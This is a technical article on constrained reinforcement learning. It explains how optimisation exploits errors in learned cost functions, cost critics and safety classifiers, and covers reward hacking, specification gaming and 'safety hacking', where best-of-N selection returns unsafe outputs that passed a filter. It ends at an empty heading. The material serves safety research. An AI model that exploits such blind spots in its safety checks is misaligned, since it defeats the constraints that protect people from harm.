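# How constrained AI agents exploit learned or misspecified cost functions

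## Constrained agents and the gap between measured and intended cost

Constrained reinforcement learning trains software agents to do a task well while limiting the harm they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained agent also receives a second number at each step, called the cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest total reward among those whose total cost stays under a limit. A cost might count the steps a robot spends in a dangerous area, or the moments when a car drives too close to another. For a language model, it can be a harmfulness score from a second model.

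Measured cost is the number that training or a run-time check uses, whether an engineer specified it or a model learned it from data. Intended cost is the harm that the designers want to limit. The two rarely match exactly, and where they differ, optimisation can produce behaviour that keeps measured cost low while intended cost rises.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, a cost function and a budget d. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average, and J_C(π) for the total measured cost it runs up on average. The problem is then:

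maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The budget limits the average cost across episodes, so single episodes may exceed it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed this formalism as the standard for safety work and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The cost is 1 at each step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy may be in unsafe contact for an average of 2.5% of steps.

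Designers could subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward instead of setting a budget for harm, but a budget is easier to state and check. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

They also consider the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another, since somebody still has to specify the cost function and an error there can produce an unsafe agent. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and they conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. These points concern how to obtain a better cost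 function and leave open what optimisation does with the errors that remain in it.

### Lagrangian training

The most common way to solve a CMDP keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training. The weight on cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the training objective is:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training repeats a short loop. First, the current policy runs for a batch of episodes while the program records reward and cost separately, which gives an estimate of J_C(π). Next, the multiplier moves in proportion to the gap between that estimate and the budget, with a step size α:

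λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

If the policy averages a cost of 60 against a budget of 25 and α is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.35; if it averages 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1. The policy then changes to earn more of the penalised reward, which at each step is r − λc, where r is the reward, λ the multiplier and c the measured cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the multiplier as the "price" of violating the constraint. The multiplier keeps rising until the policy's average cost no longer exceeds the budget. Under suitable mathematical conditions, this process ends at the best policy that the budget allows, though the policy may exceed the budget many times on the way.

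The constraint usually reduces reward considerably. Over the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, PPO, a widely used unconstrained algorithm, earned about four times the normalised return of its Lagrangian version (1.0 against 0.24). Part of that gap comes from a four-legged robot that never learned to walk safely. Much of the rest is reward the agent could collect only through behaviour that the measured cost penalises. A flaw in the measured cost can let a constrained agent collect some of that reward.

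### Where learned components enter

A Safety Gym cost function is a few lines of code that can read the exact state of the simulation. Outside a simulator, at least one part of the constraint normally has to come from data, and this happens in three places.

The cost model scores how harmful a single step is, where the step is a state, an action or a written response. If it returns a yes or no instead of a score, it is a cost classifier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers both the cost function and the budget from preferences, for cases where nobody can write the cost down. The learned constraint then replaces the true one in the CMDP, and the method requires the two to be functionally equivalent. This condition is demanding because training uses only the learned constraint.

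The cost critic estimates the total cost still to come, which the policy update needs because an action that is harmless now can lead to harm fifty steps later. This estimate can be wrong even when every cost label is right. To check such estimates, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compares them with the average cost over 1,000 real episodes under the same policy.

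A safety filter checks each action the policy selects and replaces those it classifies as unsafe before they reach the environment. In the driving example of Kushwaha and colleagues, the filter enforces a minimum distance to other vehicles at every step, which a limit on average cost cannot do. A filter needs a model to predict the effects of an action, and that model may also be learned.

A worked example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the critic and the filter. A drone serving as a mobile base station chooses among three actions when the multiplier for network delay is 4. Flying to a crowded spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 over average behaviour, but it adds to expected delay, with a cost advantage of 1.4. Its penalised score is 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering scores 2.0. Flying to a charger scores 2.7, but the textbook keeps that action as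 a fallback. The filter also rejects the flight to the crowded spot, so the drone hovers.

Suppose the critic had estimated the added delay of the first action at 0.4 instead of 1.4. The action's penalised score would then be 3.6, the highest of the three, and only the filter would prevent the drone from taking it. If the filter had a matching error, the drone would take the action with the most reward and the most harm, and the measured cost would look acceptable throughout.

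### Measured cost plus an error

Let h(s,a) be the intended cost of taking action a in state s, and c(s,a) the measured cost. Let J_H(π) be the total intended cost of a policy. Then:

J_H(π) = J_C(π) + E(π)

The error term E(π) depends on the policy, and its form explains most of what follows. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the total reward of a policy as a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by the number of times the policy is expected to visit that state and take that action. The same holds for cost. With F_π(s,a) for the visit count:

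E(π) = Σ F_π(s,a) × [h(s,a) − c(s,a)]

The terms in the square brackets are fixed once the cost function is fixed. The visit counts are the part that training changes. (A critic adds a further error, the difference between the predicted and the actual total, and this too varies with the policy.)

Safety Gym has a small case of such an error built in. In the first constrained level of its goal task a fragile vase stands in the scene, but hitting it costs nothing. Suppose a designer cares about the vase as much as about the hazards. The bracket is then 1 for every step that touches the vase, and E(π) is the expected number of such steps. A policy that wanders about might touch the vase on two steps per episode. A policy trained to reach goals quickly might find that the shortest safe-looking path runs through it, and touch it on sixty. The measured cost can be 25 or less in both cases. (The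 two vase counts are invented for illustration.)

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits the first term of the sum but not the second. A small E(π) on the engineers' test data does not show that it will stay small after training, because training changes the visit counts. It would probably stay small for a policy that was chosen without regard to the cost function and visited similar states. But where c understates h, the agent can collect reward with too small a penalty, so training will increase visits to any such states that also give high reward. Raising the multiplier λ does not help, because it lowers the penalised reward of harmful steps that the cost function labels correctly but not of mislabelled ones, which become relatively more attractive.

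Errors in the other direction are much less dangerous. If c is at least as large as h everywhere, E(π) is zero or negative for every policy, so any policy that meets the measured budget also meets the intended one. The measured cost can therefore be inaccurate and still safe if it overstates harm, but the agent then earns less reward. The loss may be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists uselessly conservative policies among the common failures and names a critic that overestimates risk as one cause.

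### Exploitation and its look-alikes

Exploitation occurs when optimisation selects a behaviour because its measured cost is lower than its intended cost. Under this definition, the agent need not intend to exploit the flaw or represent it. An update rule that favours higher penalised reward is enough.

Plenty of unsafe behaviour in constrained agents occurs simply because training failed to keep the measured cost within budget. In experiments by Ray and colleagues, Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that tries to satisfy the constraint at every policy update, went well over budget. Averaged over the 18 environments, its excess cost was 59% of the excess that unconstrained PPO produced, against about 2 to 3% for the Lagrangian methods. They attributed this to approximation errors in the algorithm. In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier reacts late and cost can swing above and below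 the limit, an instability that *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls broadly recognised. In all these cases the problem is visible in the cost log and a better optimiser should reduce it, whereas a better optimiser tends to make exploitation worse.

Random estimation error is harder to tell apart from exploitation, because the measured cost looks fine in both cases. Any learned model makes some mistakes, and any policy will run into a few of them. In exploitation, optimisation has selected for policies that run into them. One test that follows from the definition is to strengthen the optimisation in stages, by training for longer or searching over more candidates, while holding the cost function and the environment fixed. E(π) grows under exploitation while the measured cost stays within budget, but it stays roughly level if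 the error is unselected.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows the two patterns side by side in a toy problem. A program draws N candidate outputs, discards those that a learned filter rejects and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Only 1% of candidates are unsafe and pass the filter, but their learned rewards are far noisier than those of the safe ones, so they tend to get the highest scores. With a single candidate, 2.3% of the returned outputs were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were unsafe, although every returned output had passed the filter. When the program instead picked at random among the candidates that passed, the rate stayed near its starting level. The filter made the same mistakes in both cases, so the rise came from selecting the candidate with the highest learned reward.

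Growth depends on whether the mislabelled behaviour also earns more reward. With real language models, Wachi and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 9.1% to 13.4%. When they used a different reward model, the figure fell to 6.8% instead.

The test has two practical limits. First, it needs an estimate of intended cost that does not come from the suspect cost function, which outside simulations means using human judgement or a second imperfect model. Second, a flat curve at moderate strength is weak reassurance. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments with misspecified rewards in which the true reward rose with the measured reward for a while, then suddenly collapsed.

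### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Researchers described the general phenomenon for rewards before they studied it closely for costs. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave that name to behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses its purpose, and collected about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. They warned that a stronger algorithm may find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave a formal definition: two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that, over the set of all policies, two functions avoid this only if they rank every policy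 alike or one of them ranks all policies equal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds this definition too restrictive and calls for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the later definition: a reasonable proxy is hackable if optimising it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy it started from. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 more cases, including agents that broke the intended constraints of their training environments, and conclude that large pretrained models have not removed the problem.

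Skalse and colleagues name constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to plain reward maximisation. Their theorem covers any pair of functions of this type, including cost functions, but a constraint doesn't require measured and intended cost to rank every policy the same way. It only requires that every policy within the measured budget also be within the intended one. This weaker condition can still fail in several ways. The cost critic can underestimate the future cost of actions that lead to harm later. A cost model can score harmful states or outputs as safe. A safety filter can allow a dangerous action because its model of the consequences is wrong. The cost function can omit a harm altogether, so that no amount of it counts against the budget. The rule for adding up cost can give too little weight to late harm, or average one disastrous episode with many harmless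 ones. The budget can leave no margin for error, which matters because optimising for reward tends to push a policy to the limit. The training environment can also differ from the deployment environment, so that a policy within budget during training exceeds it in deployment.

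## Errors in the learned cost critic

Even with correct cost labels, a cost critic will have some error because it learns from a limited and noisy sample of experience. This error becomes a safety problem because training repeatedly selects actions with low estimated cost, so the errors that influence the policy tend to be underestimates.

### How a critic learns from its own estimates

Q_C(s,a) is the expected total cost when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Training usually gives later costs less weight by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

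An algorithm could learn this quantity by running many episodes to the end and averaging their costs. That takes a lot of data, and the averages go out of date whenever the policy changes. Most critics use bootstrapping instead. The agent takes one step, pays cost c and arrives in state s′, and the critic's existing estimate stands in for everything after that:

target = c + γ Q_C(s′,a′)

The critic then moves its estimate for the first step part of the way towards the target. Suppose a robot hits a wall ten steps after a wrong turn. The first updates raise the estimate only for the step just before the wall, later ones raise it for the step before that, and eventually the estimate at the turn reflects the collision. An error in the estimate for a later step spreads to earlier steps in the same way.

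The critic's errors depend largely on which action a′ the target uses. In Q-learning, the target uses the action with the lowest estimated cost, so it becomes c + γ min Q_C(s′,a′). In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao and colleagues start their analysis from this version because training is meant to reduce cost whenever the policy is over budget.

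### Why the lowest of several noisy estimates is too low

Let the critic's estimate for action a be Q(a) + ε_a, where each error ε_a averages zero. The lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for any particular action b:

min_a [Q(a) + ε_a] ≤ Q(b) + ε_b

Taking averages on both sides removes ε_b. The result holds for every b, including the action that really is cheapest, so:

E[min_a (Q(a) + ε_a)] ≤ min_a Q(a)

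Even if the critic's cost estimate for each action is right on average, the lowest estimate will be too low on average, as long as errors can change which action has the lowest estimate.

Five actions might each have a true future cost of 10, the discounted total of a cost of 1 per step when γ is 0.9. If the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the lowest of the five estimates averages about 7.7.

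Bootstrapping compounds this shortfall of 2.3. If the estimates in the next state have an average bias of B, the new target has a bias of 0.9 × (B − 2.3). Repeated updates converge to the point where these two biases are equal, at about −21. The critic would then predict a total cost of about −11, even though the total cannot be negative when no step has a negative cost.

The impossible prediction suggests that the calculation relies on strong assumptions. It requires all five actions to have the same cost in every state. If one action had a cost of 10 and the others 20, errors of this size would almost never change which action had the lowest estimated cost, and the bias would nearly vanish. The errors also have to be independent, but a neural network tends to make similar errors for similar actions. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the bias halves to about −10.5. Errors of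 the same size also have to recur at every step without being corrected by experience. Every update has to use the lowest estimate, but in a constrained agent reward also affects the choice of action, and cost has no effect on it while the multiplier is zero. So −21 is a worst case, though some downward bias remains under much weaker assumptions.

### The second route, through the actor

Many constrained agents never compute a minimum over actions. They have an actor, the network that holds the policy, and training adjusts it in small steps towards actions that the critics score well. Suppose the cost critic's estimate equals the true cost plus an error e(s,a), and let Q_R be the corresponding total for reward. The actor then climbs:

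Q_R(s,a) − λQ_C(s,a) − λe(s,a)

The last term is a bonus for any action whose cost the critic underestimates, and the bonus grows with λ.

As with mislabelled steps, reward determines which of these mistakes matter. Suppose λ is 2 and two actions each have a true cost of 4 but an estimated cost of 1. The first has a reward of 6, so it scores 4, and the second has a reward of 1, so it scores −1. A harmless action with a reward of 3 scores 3. The policy moves to the first action, even though its correct score is −2. Underestimating the second action's cost has no effect because that action still scores less than the harmless one.

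If the critic underestimates an action's cost and the agent keeps taking that action, the agent incurs the real cost, and the new data should eventually correct the critic. These errors therefore show up in the cost log, unlike errors in the cost function itself. But the harm comes before the correction, which can be slow if the algorithm also uses the critic to set the multiplier. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward critic can be far off and still useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas training compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the true cost is 27, the estimate 23 and the budget 25, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

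Wu and colleagues measured the cost critic's bias in SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of a widely used off-policy algorithm, which also learns from data collected by earlier policies. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the agent satisfied its constraint poorly.

Gao and colleagues made the same comparison, with averages over 1,000 episodes, for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, a method that uses a feedback controller to damp swings in the multiplier. Both critics consistently underestimated cost across the environments. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence that a minimum over noisy estimates causes it, because both methods train the critic to predict the cost of the current policy, with no minimum in the target.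 A critic that starts near zero and learns slowly would also underestimate cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the critics underestimated them early in training, and the constraint violations occurred in the same period.

### Adding cost near remembered harm

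Gao and colleagues propose a remedy called MICE, short for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation. It raises the critic's estimates near places where the agent has recently incurred a cost. After each batch of episodes, a memory stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a positive cost, compressed by a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them. For each new state, the method finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra, "intrinsic" cost:

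c_I = √(Σ K), where K = ξ / (distance² + ξ) and ξ = 0.001

A stored state identical to the present one adds 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 1 adds about 0.001. Ten identical neighbours thus give an intrinsic cost of 3.2 and ten neighbours at a distance of 1 give 0.1, before the method normalises the values. The critic's target becomes:

target = c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′,a′)

A fixed weight β could turn underestimation into overestimation, so MICE corrects the weight as training proceeds. Let ε be the critic's estimate minus the true value, α the step size and n the number of updates so far:

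β_new = max{0, γⁿ(β − αε/c_I)}

An underestimate makes ε negative and pushes β up, and an overestimate pushes it down.

The main experiments covered four navigation tasks in Safety Gym and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost budget of 25. The paper reports the results as learning curves, without a table of final costs or returns. On these curves, MICE violated the constraint much less often than PID Lagrangian and CUP, another constrained algorithm, with similar or better returns. In the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within budget throughout training. Saute and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, met the constraint about as well in those tasks but had lower returns. The critic's bias under MICE also moved close to zero.

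An ablation suggests that the location of the extra cost matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3.

The correction factor depends on the true value, which is unknown, so MICE substitutes the discounted cost along episodes sampled from the current policy. This is an improvement because sampling error does not consistently run high or low and shrinks with more episodes, whereas the bias from taking a minimum does not average out. But the sample is least reliable for rare, severe harm. If a policy causes an accident in one episode out of 1,000, a batch of 20 episodes will contain no accident 98% of the time. A critic that correctly allows for the accident will then look too pessimistic, and the formula will lower β. The sampled costs also come from the same cost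 function, so they leave out any harm that the function misses.

The memory has a similar limit, since it holds only harm that has already happened. When cost labels are noisy, Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold. But if the critic estimates that cost, the memory could leave out states whose future cost the critic underestimates.

The case for MICE rests on its experiments, because the theory adds little assurance. The convergence proof assumes a finite problem, a lookup table instead of a neural network, and infinitely many visits to every state and action. It also requires the intrinsic cost to shrink to zero. The factor γⁿ ensures this, but as written it shrinks the correction even if underestimation persists. A separate theorem bounds the cost of each updated policy by the budget, minus a term for the intrinsic cost, plus an error term.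 With the experiments' settings (γ of 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on how far each update may move the policy), the error term is about 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage in any state. Even if that advantage were only 0.1, the error term would let the cost exceed a budget of 25 by 140.

### Using several critics

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In place of a single estimate, training uses an upper confidence bound:

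mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

If four critics estimate the future cost of an action at 4, 5, 6 and 9, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.9. Adding k standard deviations to the mean gives a bound of 6.9 when k is 0.5 and 9.7 when k is 2. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the highest of four estimates when it checks an action at deployment, so that a single low estimate cannot make the action pass as safe. The paper presents this rule as a heuristic.

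In the earlier example with five actions, using the higher of two independent critics' estimates for each action raises the expected minimum from 7.7 to about 9.2. Using the highest of four raises it to about 10.5, slightly above the true cost of 10. If the critics all make the same errors, the expected minimum stays at 7.7 regardless of how many there are.

Real critics fall between these extremes. Gao and colleagues compared MICE with using the higher of two critics' estimates in two navigation tasks. Using the higher estimate reduced underestimation but did not eliminate it, which they attributed to correlation between the networks. In a button-pressing task with rare costs, Wu and colleagues' upper bound did not overestimate cost early in training, when caution mattered most. Li and colleagues note a related weakness in their own method, that critics trained on shared data may give overly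 similar estimates for situations outside that data.

Even so, the upper bound helped considerably. When Wu and colleagues set k to zero, violations rose significantly, and on two of the tasks the agent never reached a policy that satisfied the constraint. Too large a k reduced reward, because the agent rejected policies that were within budget but had uncertain estimates. The bound adds a safety margin that varies with how much the critics' estimates differ. Their full method, CAL, also adds a quadratic penalty that holds the policy near the edge of the conservative region, to keep this margin from staying needlessly wide. The agent collects more data there, so the critics' estimates converge and the edge moves towards the true budget.

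Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The bidding policy could change only once a week and had to meet each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in normalised payments of 226, against 96 for the best of the other methods, and its violation rate was 17.3% against 19.5%. Conservative cost estimates did not reduce revenue here, but most of the violations remained.

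### Distributional critics and fixed datasets

A distributional critic predicts the spread of possible future costs instead of their average, usually as a list of quantiles. The agent can then limit the average cost of the worst outcomes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) as using this approach. It protects against unlucky outcomes in an environment that the critic has learned well. It protects less against gaps in the critic's training data, because a critic trained on data without collisions can predict low costs across the whole distribution.

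Li and colleagues combine the two ideas in COX-Q, which pools the quantiles from several critics and discards the lowest. With pooled values of 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12, discarding the two zeros raises the average from 4 to 6. On the speed-limit tasks, this kept test costs well below the budget. In navigation, where both costs and goals were rare, discarding quantiles could suppress learning, so they kept all the pooled quantiles and trained the actor on an upper estimate of the worst outcomes. The bias then converged to zero, while the other methods were too conservative or unstable. But the early underestimation remained, and Li and colleagues conclude that it limits performance in such tasks more than the exploration method does.

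An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot correct an underestimated cost in the usual way, by trying the action and observing the result. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) therefore deliberately raises the critic's estimates. It fits the critic to the data while requiring the average estimate for unsafe actions, and for actions outside the data, to be at least a chosen threshold. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, also use a pessimistic cost critic, but add a penalty for moving away from the behaviour that produced the data. They prove that the new policy's cost exceeds that of the old behaviour by at most an amount that depends on the distance between the two. If the old behaviour was unsafe, such as reckless driving, a policy that stays close to it can also be unsafe.

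### The case for optimism about cost

When an agent overestimates an action's cost, it may avoid the action and so collect no data that could lower the estimate. McCarthy and colleagues argue that cautious agents can get stuck this way, and they demonstrate it in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if one is present, while the long route always costs 4. The agent's average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes must stay within a budget of 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which satisfies an ordinary constraint on average cost but not this stricter one, so the long route is correct.

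WCSAC found the long route in 60% of ten training runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in 30% when it was 10%. In the failed runs it took neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long one. Their alternative, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), found the long route in 100% of runs at the 15% chance and 80% at the 10% chance. ORAC trains the same risk-averse policy for deployment but collects data with a second policy, which it shifts towards actions with a high upper estimate of reward and a low lower estimate of cost. The agent therefore tries actions because their cost might be low.

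ORAC's gains were smaller on larger tasks. In a simulated building, it raised reward from −1,418 to −1,299, while the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes hardly changed (703 against 700, with a limit of 720). In Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, most differences were within the spread between training runs. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration.

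Li and colleagues measured the harm from that exploration in three simulated driving scenarios. The table totals their results across the scenarios. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road during training, and the last two columns cover 6,000 test episodes.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Test collisions | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC-style exploration | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
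| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

The agent with ORAC-style exploration had far more accidents in training than CAL but fewer in testing. Optimism may not explain all of the improvement, because this agent also used the newer quantile critics and often avoided collisions without reaching its destination in time. COX-Q is a cleaner comparison because it has the same type of critics. It also explores optimistically, but changes direction when reward and cost conflict, and takes a smaller exploratory step when a full one would raise the estimated cost above the budget. COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events in training as the ORAC-style agent and slightly fewer test collisions. Li and colleagues trained each driving agent only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

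These results are consistent with the case for conservative critics, since ORAC is optimistic only while it gathers data. In a simulator, the extra accidents use computing time and a better final policy may justify them, but on a real road they are the harm that the constraint was meant to prevent. COX-Q's limit on exploration reduces their number, but it depends on an accurate cost critic. Li and colleagues concede that the limit does not work effectively early in training, when the critic has seen little data.

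## Blind spots in learned cost classifiers

A blind spot is a region of harmful states or outputs that a cost classifier labels safe. Because the classifier produces the labels in the cost log, these states add no cost to the log, however often the agent visits them. The log therefore doesn't show the classifier's errors, though it does eventually show a cost critic's underestimates.

### Training a classifier and measuring its accuracy

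A cost classifier learns from examples that people or a slower, more compute-intensive program have labelled safe or unsafe. For each example x, the network outputs p(x), its estimated probability that x is safe. Training reduces a loss of −log p(x) on safe examples and −log(1 − p(x)) on unsafe ones. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss. An unsafe example with p(x) = 0.99 adds 4.6, while one with p(x) = 0.6 adds 0.9. Engineers then choose a threshold b and treat everything with p(x) ≥ b as safe.

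Developers check a cost classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of its training. The resulting accuracy weights each region of states by its share of those examples, so a blind spot that contains one in a thousand of them can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But training the agent changes how often it visits each state. If the blind spot brings high reward, its share of the agent's visits can grow far beyond one in a thousand.

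Labelling every state separately takes a lot of human time, so Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, collect labels for whole segments of behaviour. An evaluator watches an episode and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. But that product collapses over long segments (100 steps at 0.95 each give 0.006), which makes training unstable. Their method, RLSF, instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data the classifier converges to:

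p(s,a) = d_g(s,a) / [d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)]

Here d_g and d_b are how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF labels a step unsafe if p is below one half. Suppose a harmless stretch of floor beside a hazard appears in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones. Its p is 0.4, so the classifier wrongly labels it unsafe. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its p is 0 and the classifier always labels it correctly.

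All the errors thus overstate harm. Chirra and colleagues' proof that this keeps the true cost within budget requires the labelled data to cover every state and action. They acknowledge that this fails in practice, because the policy changes during training and reaches states that the classifier has never seen. There the network extrapolates, and it can err in either direction. (Their response is to ask for new labels when an episode contains enough unfamiliar states.)

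### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues' toy problem used constrained best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and returns the highest-scoring one that passes the filter. This is about the simplest way to optimise against a classifier, and because it involves no training, the effect of optimisation is easy to isolate.

Wachi and colleagues call the set of outputs with p(y) ≥ b the proxy-feasible set. It has two parts:

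- A contains the accepted outputs that really are safe.
- B contains the accepted outputs that are unsafe.

Safety hacking occurs when the program returns an output from B. If the classifier rejects every candidate, the program returns nothing, which does not count as hacking.

Contamination is the presence of B in the proxy-feasible set. Its size, κ, is the fraction of accepted outputs that are unsafe when the model generates normally. Ranking the accepted candidates by reward can raise the chance of returning an unsafe output above κ, and that increase is called amplification. In Wachi and colleagues' toy problem, each candidate has a 39% chance of falling in A, 1% of falling in B and 60% of being rejected, so κ is 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%. Choosing randomly among the accepted candidates returns an unsafe output at near that rate, so almost all of the rise to 99.96% is amplification.

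### How the best unsafe candidate comes to win

The outcome depends on which part of the proxy-feasible set supplies the highest score. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single candidate falls in A and has a learned reward above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for B. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for any t:

Pr(safety hacking) ≥ [1 − Ψ_A(t)]^N − [1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t)]^N

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted candidate scores above t. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which no accepted candidate of any sort does. In the cases that remain, at least one unsafe candidate scores above t and every safe one scores below it, so the unsafe candidate wins. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives an upper limit, for any s:

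Pr(safety hacking) ≤ 1 − [1 − Ψ_B(s)]^N + [1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s)]^N

The lower bound is simplest when some unsafe outputs score higher than any safe output can. If t is the highest possible safe score, Ψ_A(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − [1 − Ψ_B(t)]^N. With Ψ_B(t) = 0.01, the probability of hacking is at least 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500.

The probability of hacking can approach 1 as N grows, even if safe scores have no upper limit. NΨ_A(t) is the expected number of safe accepted candidates that score above a threshold t, and NΨ_B(t) is the expected number of unsafe ones. The probability approaches 1 if t can rise with N so that NΨ_A(t) goes to zero while NΨ_B(t) grows without limit. This condition depends on the upper tails of the two reward distributions, the small fractions of outputs with extreme scores, so it can hold even when safe outputs score higher on average.

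In the toy problem, safe outputs have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe accepted outputs have a true reward of 0.2. The learned reward adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe outputs and 1 for the unsafe ones. The table shows how many of each to expect above three thresholds, calculated from these settings.

| Learned reward above | Safe, per million candidates | Unsafe but accepted, per million candidates |
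|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61,900 | 2,120 |
| 1.4 | 526 | 1,150 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 548 |

As the search grows, the winning output moves from a range where safe outputs are plentiful to one where almost none remain. Among 8,192 candidates, the expected number scoring above 1.8 is 4.5 for unsafe outputs and 0.0009 for safe ones. These counts give a lower bound of 98.8% on the probability that the returned output is unsafe, close to the simulated 99.96%. The larger search made the returned output less likely to be safe and also lowered its average true reward, from 0.786 with one candidate to 0.200.

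Wachi and colleagues ran controls that support this explanation. When they gave unsafe outputs the same noise as safe ones, the hacking rate fell to zero by 32 candidates and the true reward approached 0.8. With intermediate noise (standard deviation 0.6), the hacking rate was 69.7% at 8,192 candidates. When they removed the unsafe accepted outputs, no hacking occurred at any number of candidates.

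High accuracy does not prevent the failure. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible outputs, in which the model produces the unsafe one with probability ε. The classifier accepts both, and the learned reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. Both learned models have average errors proportional to √ε, which can be made arbitrarily small. But the program returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − δ if there are log(1/δ)/ε of them. If ε is 0.001, the classifier is right 99.9% of the time, yet about 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of returning the unsafe output. Cutting the classifier's error rate to a tenth only raises the required number to about 30,000.

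The proof shows that such cases exist. How common they are depends on whether reward models give their most extreme scores to unsafe outputs that a filter has missed. The toy problem assumes they do by giving those outputs noisier rewards.

### Language models and the choice of reward model

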